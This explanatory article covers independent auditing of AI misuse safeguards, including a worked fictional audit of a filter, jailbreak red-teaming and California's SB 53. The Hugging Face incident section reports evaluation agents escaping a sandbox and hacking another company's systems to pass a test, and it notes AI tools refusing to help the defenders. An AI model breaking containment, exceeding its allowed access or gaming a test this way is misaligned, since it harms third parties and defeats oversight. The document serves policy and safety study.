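# Independent auditing of AI safeguards against outside standards

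## AI safeguards and the standards they are tested against

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops an AI model from causing serious harm or helping a person cause it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose models that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks alone. The knowledge that lets a model tutor a chemistry student or repair a company's network would also help someone make a poison or break into the network, so developers use safeguards to limit what a given user can get from the model. Developers mostly decide for themselves how strong the safeguards must be and whether they are strong enough. Some researchers and legislators want independent testers, licensed or run by government, to judge the safeguards instead, against standards the developer did not write.

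### Safeguards and how testers probe them

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, such as a request for a program that would lock up a hospital's files. A filter, which engineers often call a classifier, is a separate program that reads the messages going to and from the model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it. An output filter checks the reply and can cut it off if, for example, a short story about a bomb-maker turns into a parts list. Account monitoring covers whole conversations over days or weeks. Fifty questions about one firm's login page may each look innocent, but together they give the provider's staff reason to suspend the account. Developers also use access controls, which can give a vetted vaccine laboratory, for example, a version with looser limits on biology than the public version has.

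The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines misuse safeguards in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical interventions that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Other measures guard against the model's own conduct. The main one is the sandbox, a computing environment that a developer closes off from outside systems so that a model under test cannot do damage outside it.

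A safeguard test assumes that a model has a dangerous ability and measures how hard it is for someone to reach it, whereas a capability test measures the most the model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it. Capability testers therefore remove anything that might hold the model back, including refusals and filters. Developers need both kinds of test, because capability results show how much the safeguards have to hold back. The usual way to test safeguards is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail as an adversary would. A trick that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all harmful requests of a given kind.

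Capability tests and red teaming both make a product seem safer than it is when they are done with too little effort. The tests underestimate what the model can do, and the red team overestimates how well the safeguards work. A developer who is short of time can therefore get a reassuring result without being dishonest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a release can go ahead on schedule.

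### Who writes the standard, and who applies it

A specification is a written statement, fixed before testing, of what a safeguard must achieve, under what conditions, and how testers will measure it. "Our filter is robust" does not meet this definition. A hypothetical specification might require that six testers, each with forty hours and only public tools, fail to find a universal jailbreak for requests about nerve agents, and that the filter block no more than one in a thousand ordinary chemistry questions. The limit on blocking ordinary questions is needed because a filter that blocked everything would pass any test that measured only resistance to jailbreaks. The specification must be fixed before testing because a tester who sets the pass mark after seeing the score can pass almost any safeguard. An outside specification is one written by someone other than the developer.

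Many developers already publish a frontier AI framework, a document similar to a specification that explains how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had one in May 2025. It also suggests that a reviewer might first have to translate the framework into a list of checkable controls, which indicates how much these documents can differ from a specification in the strict sense.

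In a self-assessment, the developer tests its own safeguards and judges the result, with or without testers it has invited. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what its own framework promises. In an adequacy assessment, an outsider judges whether the safeguards are good enough by a standard the developer did not set. For example, if a restaurant's own rules require its fridge to be below 12 degrees and the fridge is at 11, a compliance auditor would be right to pass the kitchen, but an adequacy assessor using a public limit of 8 degrees would also be right to fail it. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction, though they prefer the word "review" for checks that a company takes on voluntarily.

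Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against "relevant standards", in each case with deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence a sceptical outsider can place in the conclusions. A high level means that the auditor took little on trust, but the standard may still have been undemanding.

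People defend four positions in this debate, which differ on who writes the standard and who applies it.

| Position | Who writes the standard | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment with disclosure | The developer | The developer, which publishes the results |
| Compliance audit | The developer, in its framework | An outside auditor |
| Licensed auditors and a public standard | A public body, or a private one with government approval | Private auditors with a government licence |
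| Testing by government | A government body | Government testers |

Supporters of licensing call the private auditors independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

Who tests a safeguard and what standard they test it against are separate questions. A fully independent auditor who has only the developer's own framework to work from can report broken commitments, but has no basis for objecting to weak ones. A demanding public standard achieves little if the developer runs the test alone and decides how rigorous to make it. This combination of an outside standard and a developer who does the testing is a fifth possible arrangement. European manufacturers of many ordinary goods test their products this way before they affix the CE mark. An AI developer could do the same with AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, whose five principles form a step-by-step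 plan.

### The Hugging Face incident

By 2026 the leading AI models were capable enough for weak safeguards to matter. In August, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published on behalf of the research group FAR.AI, set a minimum standard for safeguards and reported that some leading models fell short of it while others withstood all the attacks in the test. By then, an accident at OpenAI had already turned safeguards from a specialist concern into a political issue.

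In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it did not intend to release, could attack software. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, a model must turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum ability, as it explained when it disclosed the incident (OpenAI, 2026). The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own, in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, but they could connect to an internal service to install software packages.

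There had been warnings. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in training had reached the internet through that service by 26 May, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around the same time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package service went down, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

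The next day, agents regained internet access through a previously unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems, partly with login credentials they had found exposed online, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, went to the police, and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators linked the company's own agents to the attack on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

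In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objects to headlines that called the agents rogue. He says the agent did what its makers asked, but cheated to do it. OpenAI is more critical and calls the behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what the developer intended. It partly blames some test tasks that turned out to be impossible.

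None of this tested OpenAI's misuse safeguards, because the company had switched them off. OpenAI maintains that its production systems would have flagged the attack. Its preliminary experiments suggest that the production system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to break into out-of-scope infrastructure to below one per cent of its earlier level. A second model, which reviews risky actions before they go ahead, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tried it on. These figures may well be right, but they are self-assessment. OpenAI devised, ran and marked the tests itself after spending weeks reconstructing the attack, which made it much easier to catch than a new one would be.

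The sandbox failed, as did the monitoring and human judgement around it. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system with no monitoring by default. OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that a sandbox connected to a package service was not truly sealed; nuclear operators often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. A compliance auditor using OpenAI's idea of isolation and an adequacy assessor using Khlaaf's could have inspected the same network in June and reached opposite verdicts.

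The incident reflects poorly on self-testing, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often self-testing fails. Each time the runs could have been stopped for good before 19 July, OpenAI's staff made the decision using the company's own criteria, and the work continued or soon resumed. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. We can only guess whether an outside auditor would have done better. An auditor assigned to probe a chatbot's filters would never have looked at the research network. Brundage and colleagues had argued in January that audits should cover information security and the internal use of models as well as released products, and the incident strengthens the case for that wider scope.

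Booth points out that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the incident, since the reporting rules in California and New York cover only far more serious events. OpenAI did invite in two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms. The three spent six days on the premises in all and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the engagement. The three did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their task, so the assurance about production safeguards still rests on the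 company's word.

Misuse safeguards came up only once in the Hugging Face incident, when they hindered the company's defence. American AI tools refused to help it respond to the attack, and it turned to a Chinese model, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to mount one. A specification that counted only successful jailbreaks as failures would have scored those refusals as successes.

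### Audits without an agreed standard

Before the incident, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews, as Homewood and colleagues noted in May 2025. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, six members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large developers. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one of the sponsors cited that week's escape. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and wrote that those at Anthropic would have access comparable to its own risk teams'.

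In December 2026 there was still no accepted account of what a rigorous audit of these promises involves. Krywko had reported in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no such standard existed, even as companies and politicians gave auditors more to do. AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release. But Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at AAL-1, the lowest of their four grades, and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet achievable for technical and organisational reasons. Developers who allow outside assessments usually do so under private contracts, and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it the public sees.

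*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report that the Centre for the Governance of AI published in June 2026, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, to compare one model's with another's, or to decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. An assessment of adequacy would have to begin with these questions, and they are unsettled even for biological misuse, a danger to which developers have given particular attention. The report proposes, among other things, shared benchmarks, published false-alarm rates and a separate verdict for each version of a model that a company offers, because the same model may reach different customers with different protections. Present evaluations deal largely with model-level safeguards and leave parts of the rest unexamined, including access controls and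 monitoring after release.

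## How an audit of one safeguard would run

There is no agreed way to judge biological safeguards, but researchers have published most of what an auditor would need. The following example shows how an auditor could combine this work. The company, the specification and all the results are fictional. A developer called Larch sells a model, Larch 2, with a filter meant to block help with biological weapons. A public body has written a specification for such filters, and an independent auditor tests Larch's filter against it.

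The closest thing to a public procedure is the five-step process that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2025. First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. Second, it lists the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out and those that maintain the other protections over time. Third, it gathers evidence, such as red-team results, and brings in third parties to collect some of it or review it. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough and writes down why, ideally for outsiders to criticise. AISI wrote the process for developers, so the company both sets the requirements and judges whether it has met them. An audit against an outside specification leaves neither decision to the company.

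### The harm and the attacker

The public body starts by defining the harm as practical help that brings someone closer to making and releasing a pathogen that could cause a large outbreak. It then has to describe the person receiving that help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes a novice with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The specification for Larch uses the same description.

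The choice of attacker limits what a pass can mean. A filter that holds against a novice may fail against a trained virologist, who needs less help, or against someone with practice at breaking safeguards. FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that such practice multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. If Larch wrote this part of the specification, it could choose an attacker who asks once and gives up at the first refusal. The numbers in the final report would then be accurate but irrelevant to the danger that worries people.

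### The pass mark

The specification sets four limits:

- The filter must miss fewer than 1% of plainly worded harmful requests, with 95% confidence.
- Six expert testers, working forty hours each, must fail to find a universal jailbreak.
- The filter must block fewer than 1% of ordinary biology questions, again with 95% confidence.
- Larch's staff must review every serious alert within 24 hours and close any reported jailbreak within 14 days.

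The forty hours are the hardest of these numbers to defend. Clymer and colleagues offer a way to derive such a figure. Suppose a novice would make r harmful requests to an unprotected model at a rate of Q a day, and that evading the safeguards for all of them adds E(r) days. The novice's chance of success on day r/Q + E(r) with the safeguards is then the same as on day r/Q without them. If a project needs 60 requests at three a day, and evasion adds 40 days, then 20 days of work become 60. Experts estimate how many people would persist for 60 days, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. The public body can then work out how much evasion time would keep the expected harm below its limit. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It lets critics dispute specific estimates instead of arguing vaguely about whether a filter is "strong",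 but those estimates are still expert judgements.

A developer that sets its own pass mark can also remove it. In December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) made release conditional on the model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect six months later, drops that limit and relies on an overall judgement that the risks are acceptable. The original limit was also ambiguous, because xAI had not specified whether it applied with or without jailbreaks. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* raised this objection, and a model could easily pass without jailbreaks and fail with them.

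The pass mark depends partly on definitions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes red-teaming in which testers had to find a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. A method that worked on seven of eight questions would count under FAR.AI's rule but not Anthropic's. Larch's specification uses the three-quarters rule, which is stricter on the developer.

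Developers may also write standards together. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will develop open specifications that third parties can use to check conformity. If Larch sat on the committee that wrote the specification used in its audit, the standard would be only partly an outside one.

### The system under test

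Larch 2 is available as a free phone app, a paid account with web search, and a version for vetted laboratories with looser limits on biology. The auditor picks the paid account because it is the most capable version a novice could buy. The auditor then records the model version, the reasoning setting, the tools, the filter version and the score at which the filter blocks a message. The verdict will apply only to this combination, not to the laboratory version.

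An evaluator may test a model, a configured system or a set of safeguards, and NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) stresses that these tests can support different conclusions. This matters here because Larch 2 refuses many harmful requests even without the filter. If the auditor sent its sample to the product as sold, those refusals would count in the filter's favour. For the sampling run, the auditor therefore puts the filter around a copy of the model that Larch has trained to answer everything. The red team tests the product as sold, because that is what a real attacker would face.

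If Larch chose the version, it could submit the free app for testing and let customers assume the result held for every version. It could also tighten the filter for the two weeks of the test and loosen it afterwards. Clymer and colleagues require the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the deployed ones. To check this, the auditor takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model and the filter, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and later compares it with those of the versions in public use. The auditor also buys a few ordinary accounts without telling Larch and repeats part of the test on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful outputs breaches developers' usage policies, so the specification has to permit these tests.

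### The sampling run

Biologists working for the auditor write 300 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary biology questions. They keep both sets private so that Larch cannot train its filter on them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a published benchmark they can follow when sorting the questions. Of its 542 prompts, a model should refuse 249 for everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and always answer 144. The auditor makes many of the ordinary questions similar to the dangerous ones, because SecureBio found most wrongful refusals among such questions.

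The auditor has to choose the requests itself. When AISI red-teamed the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. This leaves out any that the developer overlooked, though the arrangement may be sensible, since the developer knows what its safeguards should stop.

A language model grades the replies against checklists the biologists wrote. A harmful request counts as a miss if the reply earns at least half the score of an unprotected model's reply, the threshold in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The biologists then regrade a sample by hand. This check comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide excludes safeguard testing, so the auditor has to apply a rule written mainly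 for capability tests.

Larch's filter stops all 300 harmful requests, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that the filter stops n requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the highest p at which the filter would still have a one-in-20 chance of stopping them all. The answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

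| Harmful requests | Misses | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

So 300 clean attempts are just enough to support the claim "below 1%". With one miss, the auditor would need about 475 attempts to support it. If Larch could end the run after 100 clean attempts, perhaps because the release date had come, the evidence would support only "below 3%", but Larch could still truthfully say in a press release that the filter had stopped every attempt.

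The same method works for false alarms. The filter blocks three of the 1,000 ordinary questions, so the upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 0.8%, which is within the limit.

A low failure rate gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. A filter that misses 5% of attempts, roughly what the old xAI limit of one in 20 allowed, has about a 64% chance of letting through at least one of 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). A filter that misses 1% has about the same chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, so the specification's first limit would give little protection if Larch let an account make 100 harmful requests without suspending it.

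These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If the biologists had written 30 requests and reworded each ten times, the filter might have treated all ten versions of a request alike. The 300 attempts would then contain little more information than 30, and 30 attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. The bound also applies only to the kind of request in the sample, so it doesn't cover requests that nobody on the auditor's staff thought of.

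### The red team

The independence assumption fails for real attackers because they study each refusal and adjust their next attempt. Once a method works, they can reuse and share it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore treats ordinary safety performance and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. Two models may score alike on plain requests but differ greatly in how easily someone can get past their safeguards.

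The auditor hires its six testers on terms that Clymer and colleagues recommend. It chooses them for proven skill at evading safeguards and pays a flat wage plus a bonus for success. None holds shares in Larch, since a shareholder would gain from a quick release. They may use anything a novice could find or buy, and they may attack the easiest requests first. Account bans would interrupt the work, so the auditor keeps their accounts open, tells them when they would have lost one, and adds a penalty to their total time. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past Larch's identity checks.

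In the thirty-first hour, one tester finds a method that works on nearly every request. The auditor applies it to the original 300 requests, and the filter misses 270 of them, a failure rate of 90%, compared with less than 1% when the requests were plain. A larger sample of plain requests would not have revealed this weakness, so testers also report how many hours of expert work it took to produce the first failure.

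That figure also needs a definition. It is 31 hours if the auditor counts only the successful tester's time, but about 186 if it counts all the hours it paid for, because six people were working in parallel. The auditor also keeps the time records itself, whereas the testers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported their own development time. FAR.AI estimates the money, rather than the hours, that an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

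Developers disagree somewhat about how much help a red team should get. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving it extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a loosened filter, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than a paid tester. It also recommends keeping the red team apart from the people who built the safeguards, in case they share blind spots. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the test to the adversary and warns that too large a budget can make the danger look greater than it is. The disagreement matters most when a report gives only a pass or a fail. Readers who know how long the testers worked, how skilled they were and what advantages they had can adjust the result for a stronger or weaker attacker.

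Control over the test matters most at this stage. If Larch could stop the test after 24 hours per tester, the record would show 144 expert hours without a universal jailbreak. If its engineers could watch the attempts and patch the filter each evening, they would be tailoring it to the attacks of six particular people. The auditor therefore freezes the filter until the red team has finished, and only the auditor can end the test early.

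### Logs and response times

Staff who react quickly can limit the harm when a filter fails, so the auditor also examines what Larch did during the attack. The auditor knows when each tester made each attempt and can compare those times with Larch's logs. Monitoring flagged five of the six accounts. Staff reviewed four of them within a day, but the fifth alert came on a Friday evening and nobody opened it until Monday morning, about 60 hours later. This delay breaks the 24-hour limit, and a red team alone would not have discovered it.

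The auditor then gives Larch the successful method and times its response. Larch retrains the filter and releases the new version in nine days, within the 14-day limit. In their example, Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer updates its models against known jailbreaks every 24 hours and reduces any excessive risk within a month. They admit the one-month limit is arbitrary. In one simulation, a month was fast enough because risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

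If Larch could choose which logs to hand over, the auditor might never find out about the late alert. The auditor has some protection because it timestamps its own attempts and can ask for the record of each one. It has no such timestamps for attacks by real users, so it needs direct access to the logs to check those.

### The report

OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model has a certain ability, that safeguards resist a certain attack, and that one system outperforms another. OpenAI wants evaluators to state which kind they are testing and to disclose six things, as far as security and confidentiality allow. For Larch, the six disclosures might read as follows.

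| What OpenAI recommends disclosing | Entry in the invented audit |
|---|---|
| The claim | The filter keeps a novice from getting serious help with a pathogen |
| The content of the test | 300 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary questions, in English, with a list of topics |
| The system tested | Paid account with web search; versions of the model and filter; blocking score |
| The budget | Six testers, forty hours each; number of attempts; computing costs |
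| How testers drew out the result | Testers' skills, tools and prior knowledge; how closely they resemble the assumed novice |
| Checks on validity | Hand regrading of 60 replies, with two corrections; a search for leaked requests |

Validity checks can change a result a good deal. OpenAI gives the example of a capability test in which GPT-5.4 at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers threw out successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test. In a safeguard test, the auditor has to watch for jailbroken replies that look alarming but contain errors that would cause a novice to fail, and for harmless-looking replies that the automatic grader wrongly passes.

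The auditor reports that the filter meets the limits for plain requests, false alarms and closing jailbreaks. It fails the requirements for red-teaming and alert review, so it fails the specification. The public version of the report leaves out the requests and the successful method because they would help an attacker, but Larch receives them privately.

OpenAI's list would let a reader judge the test, but it has no entry for who paid the auditor, who could stop the work or who could edit the report. *Audit Cards* (2025) covers more of these matters, including the auditor's identity, its access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. These entries matter most when the developer has control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe non-disclosure agreements that keep vulnerabilities from the public, and developers who privately assess the severity of reported jailbreaks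 and have a reason to play it down. Under such terms, Larch could call the tester's discovery minor, and outsiders would not know enough to dispute it.

### The retest

The auditor cannot reuse its first test on the new filter, because Larch has trained the filter on the successful method and may have seen some of the 300 requests in its logs. The auditor therefore writes new requests and questions and hires new testers. This time the filter stops all 300 harmful requests, the red team finds no universal jailbreak in 240 hours, and staff review every alert within a day. However, the filter also blocks 19 of the 1,000 ordinary questions, including several about vaccine storage. Larch has fixed the weakness partly by making the filter refuse more biology questions, and the filter fails again. A third version passes every test. It blocks four ordinary questions, with an upper bound of 0.9% on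 the rate of such blocks.

The formula for clean attempts gives a rough bound for 240 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. If experts found such jailbreaks at a steady rate, the upper bound on that rate would be 3/240 per hour, or one for every 80 hours of work. The test therefore cannot rule out that a single expert would break the filter in two working weeks, on average. The rate is unlikely to be steady, since testers learn as they go, and thousands of people may be looking for jailbreaks after release.

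Repeated testing also makes it easier to pass by luck. A filter that misses exactly 1% of plain requests has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test. If Larch could take the test ten times with fresh requests and publish only the best run, the chance of at least one clean result would rise to about 40%. The auditor therefore numbers every run and publishes all of them, including the two failures.

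A pass goes out of date even when the audit was honest. Over about three months, SecureBio saw refusal rates rise for one developer's models, fall for two others' and barely change for a fourth's. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends specifying in advance how the requirements will tighten as a model becomes more useful for biology, so an unchanged filter could fail next year. Larch's specification calls for a retest every three months and after any change to the model, its tools or the filter. If Larch decided what counted as a change, it could describe a new filter as routine maintenance. The auditor relies on the fingerprint instead, and the pass lapses as soon as the filter in public use no longer matches the one it tested.

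## The case for self-assessment with disclosure

The audit of Larch's filter needed a public specification, hired attackers and several rounds of testing. Supporters of self-assessment think a developer could find most of the same weaknesses itself, sooner and without sharing its secrets with outsiders. They would let each company choose its own tests and pass marks but expect it to publish them, so that customers, researchers and courts can judge them. California has made a version of this idea law.

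### Why developers might be the best testers

A developer's staff know how they trained the model, what they have already tried and where earlier versions failed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, cites this knowledge and holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI's engineers retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see how far a malicious user might get. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), hardly anyone outside the major laboratories could have run that experiment, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods instead.

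Internal testers can also start before a model is finished and fix a weakness the same day. Larch's engineers could have begun retraining the filter in the thirty-first hour, but the auditor had frozen it until the red team finished. Delay also costs money. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay in a policy newsletter, argues that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting reduces what they earn.

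Secrecy is another reason to keep testing in-house. The Forum wants outside assessors to receive only the information they need, because a detailed description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. Each outside firm that holds such a description, or a copy of a model without its safeguards, is another place it could be stolen from.

The last argument is that the science is too young for fixed standards. The Forum says that evaluators have no common technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, which makes their results hard to compare. Hyperdimensional's essay suggests that a standard the US government issued tomorrow could be irrelevant within months.

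Industry groups made similar arguments before today's models existed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, summarised them in a report on AI accountability (*Required Evaluations*, 2024). The Business Roundtable wanted government to let industry assess itself, and the Developers Alliance wanted voluntary accountability measures. TechNet called mandatory independent audits premature. BSA, a software association, supported a legal duty to assess impacts but wanted the assessments done internally. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough for some issues, including testing before release.

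These comments covered AI in general, and some had little to do with catastrophic misuse. HRPA, for instance, opposed mandatory audits of AI in employment because there were no mature standards for measuring bias. NTIA acknowledged the lack of standards and the cost to small businesses, but still thought government should require independent evaluations where the risk warranted them, as a check on false claims.

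### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when companies steer regulation to serve their own interests, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still advises President Trump on science and technology, has repeatedly made this charge against Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. When Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits in November 2026, Sacks wrote in reply that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb these fixed costs, but that they do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives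 both sides of the exchange.

Sacks also expects a regulator to be slow. He has called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts that models would wait in line for approval while China imposed no such rules. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. On this view, a company that would have to pay for a disaster has a strong reason to test honestly, and government does not need to tell it how.

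Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to design proposals that burden only the largest developers. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn (2026) adds in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that big restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He also notes that some Chinese rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones.

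The two sides are closer than their language suggests. In October 2026 Sacks wrote about a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law, and a fixed threshold will catch ever smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. This is a good argument for a higher or movable threshold, but not for having the largest developers test themselves. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even $500,000 would be 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's main duties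 begin. An audit as thorough as Larch's might cost considerably more.

Liability is a weaker substitute for testing than Sacks implies. It applies only after harm has occurred, and a company cannot pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe. A claimant must also show that the product was defective, which is easier if a written standard defines an adequate safeguard.

### How California's SB 53 works

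*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The legislature followed with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these audits among the controversial provisions that legislators left out of SB 53.

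Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started to. The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Its main requirements, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces them, are these:

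| What the company must produce | Who sees it | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier AI framework, reviewed every year | The public | Its risk thresholds, its safeguards and how it uses outside testers |
| A report with each new or substantially modified model | The public | Which tests to run and how to summarise the results |
| A summary of risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | How to assess those risks |
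| A report of any critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Whether, in the first instance, an event meets the legal definition |

The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance. It must also follow its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it does not. Employees who work on these risks can report violations, and the law protects them from retaliation.

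The law does not set a minimum standard for safeguards, require an audit or give any agency the power to test a model. Suppose Larch were big enough for SB 53 to apply. If Larch promised in its framework to review serious alerts within 24 hours, the alert that waited 60 hours would be a violation, but the Attorney General would probably hear of it only from an employee. If Larch promised a "prompt" review, there might be no violation. Larch also would not break the law by publishing a mistaken result from a careless test, as long as the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

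The fine is small for companies of this size. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A lawsuit would also damage a developer's reputation, which may deter it more than the fine.

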